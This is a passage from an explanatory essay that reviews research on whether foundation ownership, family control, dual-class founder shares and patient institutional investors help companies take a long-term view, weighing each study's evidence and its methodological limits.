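Draheim and Franke compared the performance of foundation-owned companies and others in two ways and got different results. After adjusting returns for size, growth, debt and risk, they found that foundation-owned companies earned about 2 to 4 points less. They also compared Sharpe ratios, which measure the reward for each unit of risk by taking a company's average return, subtracting the interest rate on safe short-term lending, and dividing the result by the size of the yearly swings in return. The ratio was 1.06 for foundation-owned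 companies and 1.09 for the others, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers conclude that foundation ownership weakens performance slightly.

The larger estimate probably exaggerates the problem. To adjust for size, the researchers measured how profit changes with revenue from one year to the next within the same company. Revenue and profit tend to fall together in a bad year, so the estimated link is steep. The researchers then applied this link to differences between companies, as if a company with more revenue should always earn a much higher return. Median revenue was 151 million euros for foundation-owned companies and 109 million for the others. A difference of that size alone would lower the adjusted return of the foundation-owned companies by about 1.7 points.

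Some of the money may go to employing more people. The foundation-owned companies in the study had about twice as many employees as the others, and wages took up a share of revenue that was almost a third larger. They did not pay their employees more, and most of them cut staff about as readily as the others when sales fell. They seem to do more work themselves that other companies would buy from suppliers. Draheim and Franke think that employees gain influence when no owner is pressing for profit. They found similar effects at companies where German law gives employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The extra staff may serve the foundation's purpose if the founder wanted the company to provide work, though a critic would say the company doesn't need them.

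Like their Danish counterparts, these companies were financially cautious, borrowing less and paying out less of their profit. Bosch paid out about 3% of its net income and the car parts maker Mahle about 4%, while the average for Germany's largest listed companies was around 40%. In the international sample, by contrast, foundation-owned companies paid out more than others. This may be because all the companies in that sample had listed shares, and outside shareholders usually expect dividends.

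The German companies borrowed less but paid about the same interest rates as companies with more debt, perhaps because lenders know that a foundation-owned company will struggle to raise new capital if it gets into trouble. In a 2012 survey that Draheim and Franke cite, 95% of managers at foundation-owned companies described raising equity as a problem, and 24% called it a strong disadvantage.

Foundation-owned companies seem to perform better when the foundation shares control. In the German sample, their returns were highest, and at least as good as those of other companies, when the foundation held about 60% of the votes. Returns were between 2 and 3 points lower when the foundation held all the votes. A stock market listing lowered returns at other companies, but foundation-owned companies with a listing did no worse than the rest. The researchers infer that the foundation and the stock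 market each make up for weaknesses in the other. However, they count a company as foundation-owned even if the foundation held as little as 2% of the votes or the equity, so the results do not all describe companies that a foundation controls.

A second German study, *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* by Block, Jarchow and colleagues, compares 136 foundation-owned companies using their accounts from 2006 to 2016. Companies owned by family foundations earned about 3 percentage points more on their assets than those owned by charitable ones. Having a member of the founding family in management or on the supervisory board was associated with returns another 2.5 points higher, although that estimate is less certain. Listed and unlisted companies had about the same returns.

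Block and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in oversight. Relatives who live partly on the company's dividends have a reason to ask hard questions and often know the business, while a charitable foundation's board may consist of people who have spent their careers in charities. Standard theory predicts such a gap, but the international evidence does not support it. Schröder and Thomsen found that companies owned by charitable foundations had higher profit margins than those owned by family foundations, with no reliable difference in return on assets. Charitable foundations may work better in some countries than in others. The German sample also covers only the 136 companies that publish full accounts, out of 372 that the researchers identified.

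### Does the foundation cause the difference?

Selection could bias all of these studies, because founders with thriving companies are the most likely to set up foundations. It may also explain why foundation-owned companies are cautious, since a founder who hates debt may both build a cautious company and give it to a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues say that such selection is very likely, and that long-term thinking may lead to foundation ownership as well as result from it. The bias could also work against foundations. Block and colleagues point out that owners of weaker companies in Germany may be more inclined to choose a charitable foundation, which would make charitable foundations look like worse owners than they are.

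Schröder and Thomsen have a good reply to the simplest version of this objection. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. Other research finds that unusually high profits tend to fade within about five years as competitors catch up, so any advantage from the founder's time should have disappeared long ago. They also found that companies owned by a foundation for more than 45 years earned slightly more than the comparison group after depreciation, while those with younger foundations did not. If selection at the start explained everything, one would expect the younger group to have the advantage instead.

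This reply works if the advantage was temporary, such as a successful product at the time of the gift, but less well if it was lasting, such as a famous brand, a strong position in a small market or a careful company culture. It also doesn't account for companies missing from the data. The researchers identified foundation-owned companies from ownership records for 2020 and followed them back to 2001, so a company that went bankrupt in 2010, or that a desperate foundation sold in 2015, is unlikely to be included. The older the foundation, the more chances a weak company had to drop out, so old foundations may show good results because mostly the stronger companies remain. The comparison companies may have been selected in a similar way, which would cancel out some of the bias.

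Leaving out failed companies can also make foundation-owned companies look worse by comparison. The German sample contains only solvent companies. Draheim and Franke argue that bankruptcy is more common among the comparison companies, which are younger and carry more debt. If so, including failed companies would lower the comparison group's average more than the foundation-owned group's, and narrow the gap they found.

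Companies rarely gain or lose a foundation as an owner, so Schröder and Thomsen tested whether companies became more profitable when a charitable foundation's stake in them grew. An increase of 10 percentage points was associated with a return on assets 1.0 to 1.3 points higher. But higher profits may have caused the larger stake, because a very profitable company can buy back shares from the public, which raises the foundation's percentage even if the foundation buys no shares. The result also depends on fitting a straight line to the data. When the researchers fitted a curve instead, profits fell as the stake grew to between 20% and 25%, and did not return to their starting level until it reached about 45%.

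Their most ambitious test uses differences in national law. Some countries, such as Austria, make it easy or cheap to put a company in a foundation, while others, such as the United States, discourage it. Founders do not choose their country's law, so the law can serve as what economists call an instrument. If favorable laws make foundations more common and affect profits in no other way, any link between the law and profits must come from foundation ownership.

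The second condition is hard to accept, because countries that welcome enterprise foundations also differ from the others in taxation, education, labour relations and much else that affects profits. The estimated effect also looks too large. With this correction, the effect of foundation ownership on return on assets rises from under 3 percentage points to between 12 and 19. The average foundation-owned company in the full sample earned 12.1%, so the estimate implies that without foundation ownership it would have roughly broken even or made a loss. The instrument is probably picking up other differences between countries, so the test adds little to the case for a causal effect.

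Another reason for caution is that the funders of the international study include the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Novo Nordisk foundations, each of which controls a large company and has an interest in the answer. This does not make the results wrong, and Schröder and Thomsen published the tables that weaken their main result, although they put the smaller profit gap in an appendix. Their abstract claims only that foundation-owned companies perform at least as well as others, and they say they have not shown a universal causal effect. Block and colleagues also had a grant from a foundation, which they say took no part in the research, and their findings are unfavourable to charitable owners.

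Selection matters for anyone who wants to copy the model, even if foundations help the companies that have them. Thomsen and colleagues advise against pushing companies into foundation ownership, because a suitable company needs plenty of equity and enough cash from its own business to fund much of its growth. Most of the companies in these studies were already old and profitable enough to meet those conditions, so the results may not apply to a young company that depends on outside money.

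## Do family owners take a longer view?

Families control far more companies than foundations do. *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?* (Villalonga and Amit, 2005) cites a count of 5,232 listed companies in 13 Western European countries, 44% of them family-controlled. Family ownership is also easier to study, because every family company eventually needs a new chief executive, and researchers can compare companies that appoint a relative with those that appoint an outsider.

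### Why a family might be patient, or not

A chief executive who expects to retire in five years gains little from a project that pays off in fifteen. Parents who plan to leave the company to their children have more reason to care about such a project, because the children will collect the profits. A family may also guard the company's reputation more carefully than a hired manager would, especially if the company bears the family's name.

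Unlike foundation directors, families also have money at stake, which gives them a reason to supervise managers. In Villalonga and Amit's sample of large US companies, the families owned 16% of the shares on average.

But having so much money in one company can make a family less willing to invest. A fund that holds hundreds of companies loses little when one project fails. A family with most of its wealth in a single company could be ruined, so it may demand a higher return before it takes a risk. Take the first section's project, which cost 10 million and was worth doing at a discount rate of 8%. If a family adds 3 percentage points to that rate because it cannot spread the risk, the project's return is worth only about 9.5 million today, and the family rejects it. The company then invests as if it were under short-term pressure, even without demands from outside shareholders. The family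 could share the risk by selling shares, but it might lose control.

A family that controls a company may also be tempted to enrich itself. Suppose a family owns 30% of a company and sells it a building for 10 million more than the building is worth. The family gains 10 million from the sale but loses 3 million through its shares, and the other shareholders lose 7 million. Economists call such gains private benefits of control. Villalonga and Amit point out that a bank or fund has less reason to try this, because it would have to divide any gain among its own investors. A family therefore has stronger reasons than an institution both to stop managers from wasting the company's money and to take some of it for itself.

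The family may also want one of its members to run the company. A relative may know the business well and have its employees' trust, but the family is choosing from a handful of people.

### Founders and heirs at large companies

In one of the best-known studies, *Founding-Family Ownership and Firm Performance*, Anderson and Reeb (2003) examined the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, during the 1990s. Founding families were present in a third of them and held 18% of the shares. The family companies had a higher return on assets and a higher Tobin's q than the others, and they did better still when a family member was chief executive.

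A family chief executive can be the company's founder or a descendant who inherited the job. Villalonga and Amit distinguished between the two in a study of 508 companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, between 1994 and 2000. The table shows the average Tobin's q for each kind of leadership, excluding ten observations in which a founder was chairman and a descendant was chief executive.

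| Who led the company | Average Tobin's q | Yearly observations |
|---|---|---|
| Founder as chairman and chief executive | 3.12 | 215 |
| Founder as chairman, hired chief executive | 2.81 | 73 |
| Descendant as chairman, hired chief executive | 1.81 | 78 |
| Descendants in both posts | 1.74 | 306 |
| Family present, but in neither post | 1.94 | 359 |
| No founding family | 1.95 | 1,767 |

The family advantage in these data comes entirely from founders. Companies with a founder's descendant as chief executive were worth slightly less than non-family companies. This discount comes from the second generation, since companies run by later generations were worth about the same as non-family companies. By then, some families with weak heirs may have sold the company or hired a manager.

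It is harder to say whether founders make their companies valuable. A founder who still leads a Fortune 500 company has built it within one working life, so the sample contains only founders whose companies grew very fast. Fast-growing companies have a high Tobin's q whoever runs them, and investors in the late 1990s paid unusually high prices for growth. Villalonga and Amit reply that the list ranks companies by revenue, not market value, and they adjust for age and sales growth in their main estimates. This solves part of the problem, but the sample still leaves out founders whose companies grew slowly or failed.

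Many of these companies also lacked protection from shareholders. Villalonga and Amit counted a company as a family firm if the founder or a relative was an officer or director or owned at least 5% of the shares. Half of the family firms gave the family extra voting power through special shares or similar devices, and founder-led companies that did this were worth less than those that didn't. The founder premium is therefore poor evidence that protection from shareholders raises a company's value.

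European heirs have a better record. In a study of 275 listed German companies, Andres found that family ownership was associated with a return on assets 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points higher. Returns were highest under founders, but family companies run by a descendant or a hired manager also had higher returns than non-family companies. However, only the founder-led companies had a higher market value. Investors may have expected the heirs' companies to grow less, or the family to keep some of the gains for itself.

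### Jobs and wages in France

In *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms*, Sraer and Thesmar (2007) studied companies on the French stock exchange between 1994 and 2000, about two thirds of which were family firms. They found that family firms outperformed widely held companies whether the founder, a descendant or a hired manager ran them.

Part of the explanation is how the heirs treated employees. When an industry's sales rose or fell, companies run by descendants changed their staff numbers less than other companies. They also paid lower wages, even after the researchers adjusted for workers' age and skill. Sraer and Thesmar interpret this as an unwritten bargain in which employees accept less pay in return for more secure jobs.

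Trading lower pay for job security requires a long view. Workers might, for example, give up 3% of their pay for a promise that the company will not dismiss them in the next recession. The promise costs the company nothing in good years, so any manager would like to make it. But in a recession, a manager who needs to show a profit that quarter will be tempted to break it, and workers who foresee this will not accept the lower pay. A family that expects to employ the same workers' children can lose more from breaking its word than it would save on wages.

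The French results are the clearest sign in these studies that family owners take a long view. But low wages and steady employment could have other causes. Family companies may attract people who value security, or operate in towns with few other employers, where workers have to accept lower pay. Most of the German foundation-owned companies in the previous section offered their staff no such protection.

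### What happens when a relative takes over

Comparing companies at one point in time can make heirs look like good managers even if an outsider would have done better in the same job, because families do not choose successors at random. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) examined 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish companies, most of them unlisted, between 1994 and 2002. A relative took over in a third of the cases. Around the time of the change, operating return on assets was 7.4% at the companies that chose a relative and 6.1% at the others. Relatives therefore tended to take over healthier companies than outsiders did.

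The researchers first compared profitability in the three years before and after each change. The change in profitability was 1.4 percentage points worse at companies that chose a relative than at those that chose an outsider. Pérez-González, one of the four researchers, had found a gap of similar size in an earlier study of listed US companies. But this method doesn't show that the relatives caused the difference, because companies that expect trouble may choose differently from those that expect growth.

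Bennedsen and colleagues used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child to test whether family succession itself affects profits. Parents do not control a child's sex, but it affects who gets the job. A relative took over in 39.0% of cases when the first child was a boy, compared with 29.4% when it was a girl. The two groups of companies were similar in size, age and profitability before the change, so if their profits later diverge, the different rates of family succession are the most likely reason.

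Profitability fell by about 0.8 to 1.2 points more in the companies where the first child was a boy. The child's sex changed the choice of successor in only about one company in ten, so those companies must account for the whole gap. Dividing 0.8 by 0.096 gives a fall of roughly 8 points in each of them. The researchers get different estimates from different methods, and conclude that choosing a relative lowers profitability by at least 4 points.

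The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The average company in the sample earned only 6.5% on its assets, so a loss of 8 points would more than wipe out its profit. The estimates are imprecise, and they apply only to families whose choice depended on the child's sex, who may have paid less attention to ability than other families do. Bennedsen and colleagues checked this by comparing education and work experience, and found no significant difference between these successors and family successors in general. They also looked at successions in which the old chief executive had died, so nobody had planned the timing. They estimated a fall of 3.7 points when they used the death itself to predict who took over.

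Investment for later does not seem to explain the lower profits at companies that chose a relative. These companies did not increase their assets more than the others, and their profitability did not recover in the following years. They were no less likely to go bankrupt or close, and in the less profitable half of the sample they were more likely to. The main gap in this evidence is research spending, which seldom appears among a company's assets.

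The damage was greatest in fast-growing industries and those with highly educated workers. In industries where family succession was common, the researchers found no significant loss. A family that runs an established business with settled methods may lose little by appointing a son or daughter. However, the companies were mostly small, and those that chose a relative had average assets of about $1.4 million. Few had outside shareholders, so the study provides much evidence about heirs as managers but little about whether family control protects a company from stock market pressure.

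### Research spending is the hard case

Most evidence suggests that family-controlled companies spend less on research than other companies, the opposite of what we would expect if shareholder pressure made companies cut research. Villalonga and Amit found that family firms spent slightly less on research relative to sales, but more on buildings and equipment each year, at 26% of the value of their existing stock compared with 22% at other companies.

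Those figures do not adjust for industry, and family presence varied widely between industries. Families were present in 92% of the observations in printing and publishing, where companies do little research, but in only 14% of those in chemicals, which includes drug makers. Part of the research gap may therefore reflect the industries in which families own companies. Family firms were also younger and growing faster, which may help explain their higher spending on equipment.

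A wider range of studies also suggests that family firms spend less on research. *Are Family Firms Doing More Innovation Output With Less Innovation Input?* (Block, Hansen and Steinmetz, 2023) revisits a 2016 meta-analysis by Duran and colleagues, which statistically combined many earlier studies and found that family firms spend less on innovation but produce more of it. On this view, owners spending their own money choose projects carefully and stop the bad ones early.

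Greater output for less money does not necessarily mean a longer view, though. Suppose one company spends 10 million on small improvements to its products and gets eight patents, while another spends 20 million on an uncertain new technology and gets three. The first gets far more patents for its money, but patent counts are not enough to tell which company will be better off in twenty years. A family with all its wealth in one business has good reason to prefer the small improvements.

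Who runs the company also seems to matter. Fahlenbrach (2009) found that large US companies led by their founders invested more in both research and equipment than companies led by later chief executives. Founders may simply be more likely to stay at promising companies, so he predicted whether a founder would still be in charge from facts such as whether the company bore a founder's name when it went public. This helps only if founders who name companies after themselves are not also more ambitious for them.

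A more recent meta-analysis, *Non-Family Managers and Innovation in Family Firms* (Lyu, Dou and colleagues, 2025), compares family firms with each other. It combined 213 estimates from 101 studies and found more innovation in firms that employed managers from outside the family. The link was stronger for innovation inputs than for outputs. It was weaker where the founding generation was still in control, perhaps because founders are already willing to spend on innovation. Families that want to innovate may also be the ones that hire outsiders, so the managers may not be the cause.

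### The owner or the manager

A family can own a company without managing it, and most of the harm seems to come from family management. When Bennedsen and colleagues looked only at companies where the old chief executive's family kept a seat on the board, choosing a relative as the new chief executive lowered profits by almost the same amount as in the full sample, so the outsiders' better results did not depend on the family leaving. In the US data, family firms with a hired chief executive were worth about as much as companies with no founding family.

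Founders account for the high valuations in the United States and for the best evidence of extra research spending. Heirs can inherit a reason to care about the distant future, though not the founder's talent, and the French employment record suggests that some act on it. But families also fear losing a fortune held in one company, which may be why those that resist shareholders' demands still hold back on research.

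Many families put a relative in charge of the company, even though they could keep their shares and hire the best manager they can find. Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that they do this because the family enjoys having a relative in charge, while outside shareholders, lenders and employees bear part of the cost.

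## Does founder control through extra votes protect long-term plans?

Families and founders who sell shares to spread their risk or pay for growth eventually lose the voting majority that shields the company. Dual-class shares delay that loss. The company issues two kinds of share with equal claims on its profits but unequal votes, typically one vote for each share sold to the public and ten for each share the founder keeps. When the rocket maker SpaceX listed in June 2026, Elon Musk had a claim to about 42% of its profits and held more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira's *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026).

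Founders usually arrange their extra votes before the initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under a policy that US stock exchanges adopted in 1994, a company may list with several classes of share, but once listed it may not reduce the votes of its existing shareholders.

### The arithmetic of control

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else owns shares with one vote. The founder then has 10*s* votes for every 1 − *s* votes that the others have, so the founder's share of the votes is

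10*s* ÷ (10*s* + 1 − *s*) = 10*s* ÷ (1 + 9*s*).

This is more than half when 20*s* is greater than 1 + 9*s*, so *s* must be above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and their share of the profits.

| Founder's share of the profits | Founder's share of the votes | Wedge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 41 points |
| 20% | 71% | 51 points |
| 9.1% | 50% | 41 points |
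| 5% | 34% | 29 points |

Even the founder with 5% is hard to defeat, because the other shareholders would have to cast more than half of all their votes against the founder.

Many founders also own ordinary shares, which they can sell first. For example, a founder might own all 10 of a company's ten-vote shares and 30 of its 90 one-vote shares. The founder then has 40% of the profits and 68% of the votes. After selling the 30 ordinary shares, the founder has only 10% of the profits but still 53% of the votes.

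The sale reduces the founder's share of any loss. A pet project might cost shareholders 100 million but give the founder as much enjoyment as a gift of 20 million. With 40% of the profits, the founder would bear 40 million of the loss and drop the project. After selling down to 10%, the founder would bear only 10 million and go ahead, and the other shareholders could not stop it. They also could not stop a sound project that takes ten years to pay off, and in the early years they may not be able to tell the two apart.

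### What the extra votes protect

In a 2012 model by the economists Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao, which Adams and Ferreira summarise, a founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. With ordinary shares, the early disappointment can set off a fight for control, so the founder picks the quick project. Extra votes remove that threat, but they also let an untalented founder make little effort. In the model, the founders who choose extra votes are those with strong reputations in industries where slow projects are worth most.

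Extra votes seem to protect companies from being bought more than they protect chief executives from being replaced. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 US companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. Over the ten years after listing, the chief executive in place at the IPO could expect to serve 6.2 years at dual-class companies and 6.5 years at the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among founders, the gap was about seven weeks. Adams and Ferreira also describe a 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, which compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the others. The yearly chance that a chief executive left for a reason other than an acquisition was about 7% in both groups.

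These figures may understate founders' security, since a founder who steps down as chief executive can keep the votes. Many chief executives of dual-class companies also have few votes, because a parent company or someone else holds the shares with extra votes.

Adams and Ferreira argue that extra votes could make it easier to replace a founder whose judgement has failed. A founder knows more than any buyer about the company's future profits, and will hold out for a high price if giving up control means selling a large claim on them. If the founder controls the company with only a tenth of the shares, that claim is smaller and a price is easier to agree. One older study supports this argument. It followed 142 US companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998, and found that buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for similar companies. The lower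 acquisition rate in Aran and colleagues' more recent sample is evidence against the argument.

### Too many votes or too small a stake?

Investors' valuations offer a rough test of whether founder control does more good than harm. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) examined US dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002. Insiders, such as founders and managers, held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the profits on average. Tobin's q, a measure of valuation, tended to be higher when insiders had a larger share of the profits and lower when they had more of the votes, so a wider gap between their share of the votes and their share of the profits went with a lower valuation.

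The wedge between a founder's share of the votes and share of the profits cannot on its own show which of the two matters. It is 41 points both for a founder with half of the profits and for one with an eleventh of them, although the founder with half would lose far more from a bad decision. If companies with wide wedges are worth less, the reason may be that their founders have too little at stake rather than too much power.

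Gompers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of ownership on company value by predicting ownership from facts about each company at its listing, such as whether it was named after a person. When they did this, the link between insiders' share of the votes and value almost disappeared, while the link between their share of the profits and value mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt the method because a company named after a person probably has a founder or family involved, which can affect its value directly. The sample also contained many family and media companies, so it is weak evidence about the technology founders who use dual-class shares today.

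### An early advantage that fades

More recent studies suggest that the effect depends on the company's age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, paired dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar size and profitability that listed in the same industry at about the same time. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, a premium of about 14% over the others' 2.81. The premium then shrank, and after roughly seven years it became a discount of about 0.2 in q.

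Founders seem to account for the early premium. Among dual-class companies, only those with a founder under 49 in a top job were worth more than their single-class counterparts at the IPO. The later discount was mostly in companies where the wedge, the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits, had grown. Over the first eight years, insiders' average share of the profits fell from 44% to 34%, while the average wedge rose from 15 to 23 points. We would expect this pattern if founders sold shares, kept their votes and became less careful with other people's money.

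Cremers and colleagues warn that the high valuation may have come before the extra votes. If investors are very eager to invest in a company, its founder can demand extra votes, and the valuation may later fall because the excitement has passed. They also found that dual-class companies' sales did not grow faster after the IPO, which makes it harder to argue that protected founders were building larger businesses. And if buyers acquire more of the weaker single-class companies, the remaining ones will look better each year, and dual-class companies will seem to decline by comparison.

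Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young ones traded at a premium of about 9% over single-class companies, then lost roughly that much as they matured. Share prices rose by about 3.5% when a young company announced a switch to dual-class shares, but fell when a mature one did. When a mature company announced that it would give every share the same vote, its price rose by 4.4%, but the same news had no effect at young companies. These reactions are harder to attribute to fading excitement, because they compare each company's price just before and after the news. But companies choose when to change their voting rules, and may do so when they have other plans that investors like.

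Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when they were very common on the Brussels exchange. According to a 2025 study by Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof, which Adams and Ferreira review, share prices fell slightly at companies that had used the structure from the start and rose at those that had adopted it later. This fits the idea that the structure suits some companies and harms others. However, the law affected every company on the same day, so one chance movement in the market could look like many separate reactions.

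The early premium does not always appear either. Among companies that listed in the United States between 1990 and 1998, those with dual-class shares were worth less from the beginning, relative to their profits, than the others. Fewer of them were founder-led technology companies, which may explain the difference.

### Innovation and research

Company value is an indirect measure of patience, so changes in how companies perform as they age are also useful evidence. Kim and Michaely found that young dual-class companies operated at least as efficiently as young single-class ones, but fell behind in innovation, profit margins and output per worker as they matured. Their investment also became less responsive to good opportunities. This is the opposite of what should happen if extra votes give founders time to complete ambitious projects, because the results of those projects should become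 easier to see as a company ages.

Young companies' better record may reflect a selection effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) reports that founders are more likely to control younger companies with more valuable patents. Founders may want extra votes because their research is already going well and they want to protect it.

There is little evidence on how extra votes affect research spending. Fahlenbrach found that founder-led companies spend more on research, but this finding is about founders rather than extra votes, and most founders who still run their companies at the IPO list them with a single class of share. Adams and Ferreira list the effect of dual-class shares on long-term investment, especially in intangible assets, among the questions researchers still need to answer.

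There is slightly more evidence on physical investment. Founding families were often the largest owners of the 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares. Where insiders sold at least 2% of the company after the switch, capital spending and profitability rose relative to the rest of the industry, and the companies took more risks. This suggests that extra votes can let families spread their risk without giving up control. But the owners may have chosen to switch because they already planned to expand.

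Extra investment can also be wasteful. In a 2009 study of 503 dual-class companies, Masulis, Wang and Xie found that large capital projects added less to shareholders' wealth when insiders had many votes relative to their share of the profits. These companies also paid their chief executives more, and investors reacted worse to their acquisitions. These results could come from insiders' small share of the profits rather than their large share of the votes.

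### Should founder control expire?

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against permanent founder control in a 2017 article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They accept that a founder's vision may justify full control at the IPO. But they argue that a founder who understood the market at 30 may not understand it at 60, and that the drawbacks of control grow as the founder sells shares.

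Investors also can't count on the founder to give up the extra votes once they do more harm than good. Suppose equal voting would raise a company's value by 500 million, and control is worth 80 million to a founder who owns 10% of the shares. The founder would gain 50 million from the change but lose 80 million, and so would refuse, even though the shareholders as a group would be far better off. Founders do seem reluctant. Cremers and colleagues found that only about 20% of dual-class companies moved to equal votes within ten years of listing.

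Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose a sunset clause, a rule that ends the founder's extra votes after a set time or event. In their version, the extra votes expire after a fixed number of years unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. Cremers and colleagues think their evidence supports such a vote seven years after the IPO. Kim and Michaely found that two thirds of dual-class companies already had a sunset clause, but most of these clauses took effect only if the controller transferred shares or let their stake fall below a set level, and the controller can avoid both.

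*The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), a reply to Bebchuk and Kastiel, accepts that founders may keep control for too long but opposes a compulsory time limit on extra votes. *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (R Street Institute, 2019) explains a common argument for letting companies choose. The argument is that investors know the voting rules when they buy, so if companies still list without a time limit, regulators should presume that having none adds value.

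That presumption holds only if founders and investors bargain on fairly equal terms. Research by Aggarwal and colleagues, which Adams and Ferreira review, found that founders keep more control when private investors have plenty of money to offer, since a founder who can raise money privately has less need to please public investors. The lack of a time limit may therefore show only that founders were in a strong bargaining position. Investors can protect themselves by paying less for the shares, but a lower price doesn't improve the company's decisions ten years later.

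Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, oppose compulsory time limits on different grounds. They argue that a fixed date is arbitrary and distorts the founder's behaviour. Suppose the extra votes expire after seven years and a project needs five years to show results. A founder who starts it in the first two years can finish in time. If it started in the fifth year, it would depress profits just as shareholders decide the founder's future, so the founder has reason to prefer something quicker. Short-term pressure would then return well before the votes expire. A founder who expects to lose control may also sell the company early or take as much from it as possible beforehand.

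The vote on an extension only partly solves this problem. A founder with a convincing plan can ask for more time, but the shareholders who decide are the same ones whose impatience justified the extra votes. We have little direct evidence on how founders behave as their extra votes near expiry, because most dual-class companies have never set an expiry date.

Chemmanur and Jiao suggest reducing the extra votes at companies that perform badly for a long time. This would weaken the control of some failing founders, but it would also put founders under pressure to protect whatever measure the rule used. Kim and Michaely favour rules that controlling shareholders cannot manipulate, such as regular votes by the holders of ordinary shares.

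Some companies have tried to postpone the date when their dual-class stock expires. A Delaware court concluded that The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had followed a process that shields its extension from close judicial review. *Extending dual-class stock* proposes that companies write the conditions for an extension into their charters before the IPO, so that investors can consider them when they buy.

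### Popularity and returns

Dual-class listings have become much more common despite these criticisms. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public had more than one class of share, as did 41% of all companies that went public. The average since 1980 is about 10%. These figures come from Jay Ritter, a finance professor who keeps a database of US listings, and are cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, an October Fortune article on Anthropic's plan to give its co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

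Lichtenberg also reports that shares in dual-class technology companies beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those in single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) gives fuller results for companies that listed between 1980 and 2024.

| Companies | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
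|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | 13.8 points higher | 18.6 points higher |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | 15.4 points lower | 2.4 points lower |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | 17.1 points lower | 12.1 points lower |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | 25.8 points lower | 13.8 points lower |

Outside technology, dual-class companies lagged well behind similar companies and did only slightly better than other new listings. The headline result is an average across 309 companies, so a few big winners can move it. One company that beat its benchmark by 1,000 percentage points would raise the average by more than three points.

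The two groups of technology companies also listed at different times. Almost half of the dual-class companies went public between 2015 and 2024, compared with about 7% of the single-class companies. A fifth of the single-class companies listed in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com boom. Comparing each company with the market or with similar companies corrects for some of this difference, but not for all the luck that favored new technology companies in some periods over others.

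Even a fair comparison of returns would not measure the effect of founder control. Ritter counts returns from the closing price on the first day of trading, when investors already know who holds the votes. If they all believed that founder control made a company worth 10% more, they would pay 10% more that day and earn an ordinary return afterwards. A high return can therefore mean that the company did better than buyers expected, for whatever reason, or it can be compensation for risk. Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary shareholders in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than those in single-class companies without a family, and interpreted the difference as compensation for the risk that the family would exploit them.

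Founders with the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so those companies might have done just as well without the extra votes. Three years is also a short time to judge a structure meant to protect long-term plans. Cremers and colleagues found that dual-class companies had become worth less than their single-class counterparts about four years after that point.

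## Do patient shareholders lengthen a company's horizon without controlling it?

Many large listed companies have no controlling foundation, family or founder. Their biggest shareholders are institutions such as pension funds, insurers and mutual funds, which rarely hold enough votes to decide anything alone. Some keep their shares for many years. If that patience let managers plan further ahead, a company could have much of the benefit of insulated ownership without giving anyone permanent control.

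### Who counts as patient

Researchers cannot see how long an investor intends to keep a share, so they infer it from past trading. *The real effects of long-term investors in listed companies* (Garel, 2019) explains that the usual measure is turnover, the part of a portfolio that an investor replaces in a year. A fund that replaces half of its shares every year holds each one for about two years. Researchers who use this measure assume that investors will behave as they did before and are equally patient with every company they own. US mutual funds hold shares for only 15 to 17 months on average, but that period is not getting shorter, according to *The Long and the Short* (Tucker, 2018).

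The accounting researcher Brian Bushee sorted institutions into three classes by how concentrated their portfolios are and how often they trade. Dedicated investors concentrate their money in fewer companies and seldom trade. Quasi-indexers also seldom trade, but spread their money over many companies, as index funds do. Transient investors spread their money widely and trade often.

Patient shareholders with small stakes can together make a takeover harder. A buyer who wants more than half of a company can ignore one holder of 5% who won't sell. But if the holders of 40% refuse the price offered, the buyer needs more than five sixths of the remaining shares and will probably have to pay more. Patient shareholders can also vote against a weak director or talk to managers in private. Garel argues that they have more reason to do this, because an investor who takes months to understand a company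 can use the knowledge for years. They can also limit a drop in the share price by holding on when markets fall and others sell.

None of this binds anyone. A fund that has held its shares for ten years can sell them tomorrow, and managers know it.

An index fund is an extremely patient shareholder because it keeps a company's shares for as long as the company stays in the index. But it cannot threaten to sell, and it gains little from studying one company among thousands. Researchers still disagree about whether such funds supervise managers well. *Do index funds monitor revisited* (2026) corrects what it calls a key mistake in the method of an often-cited study that found harm, and finds no evidence of that harm.

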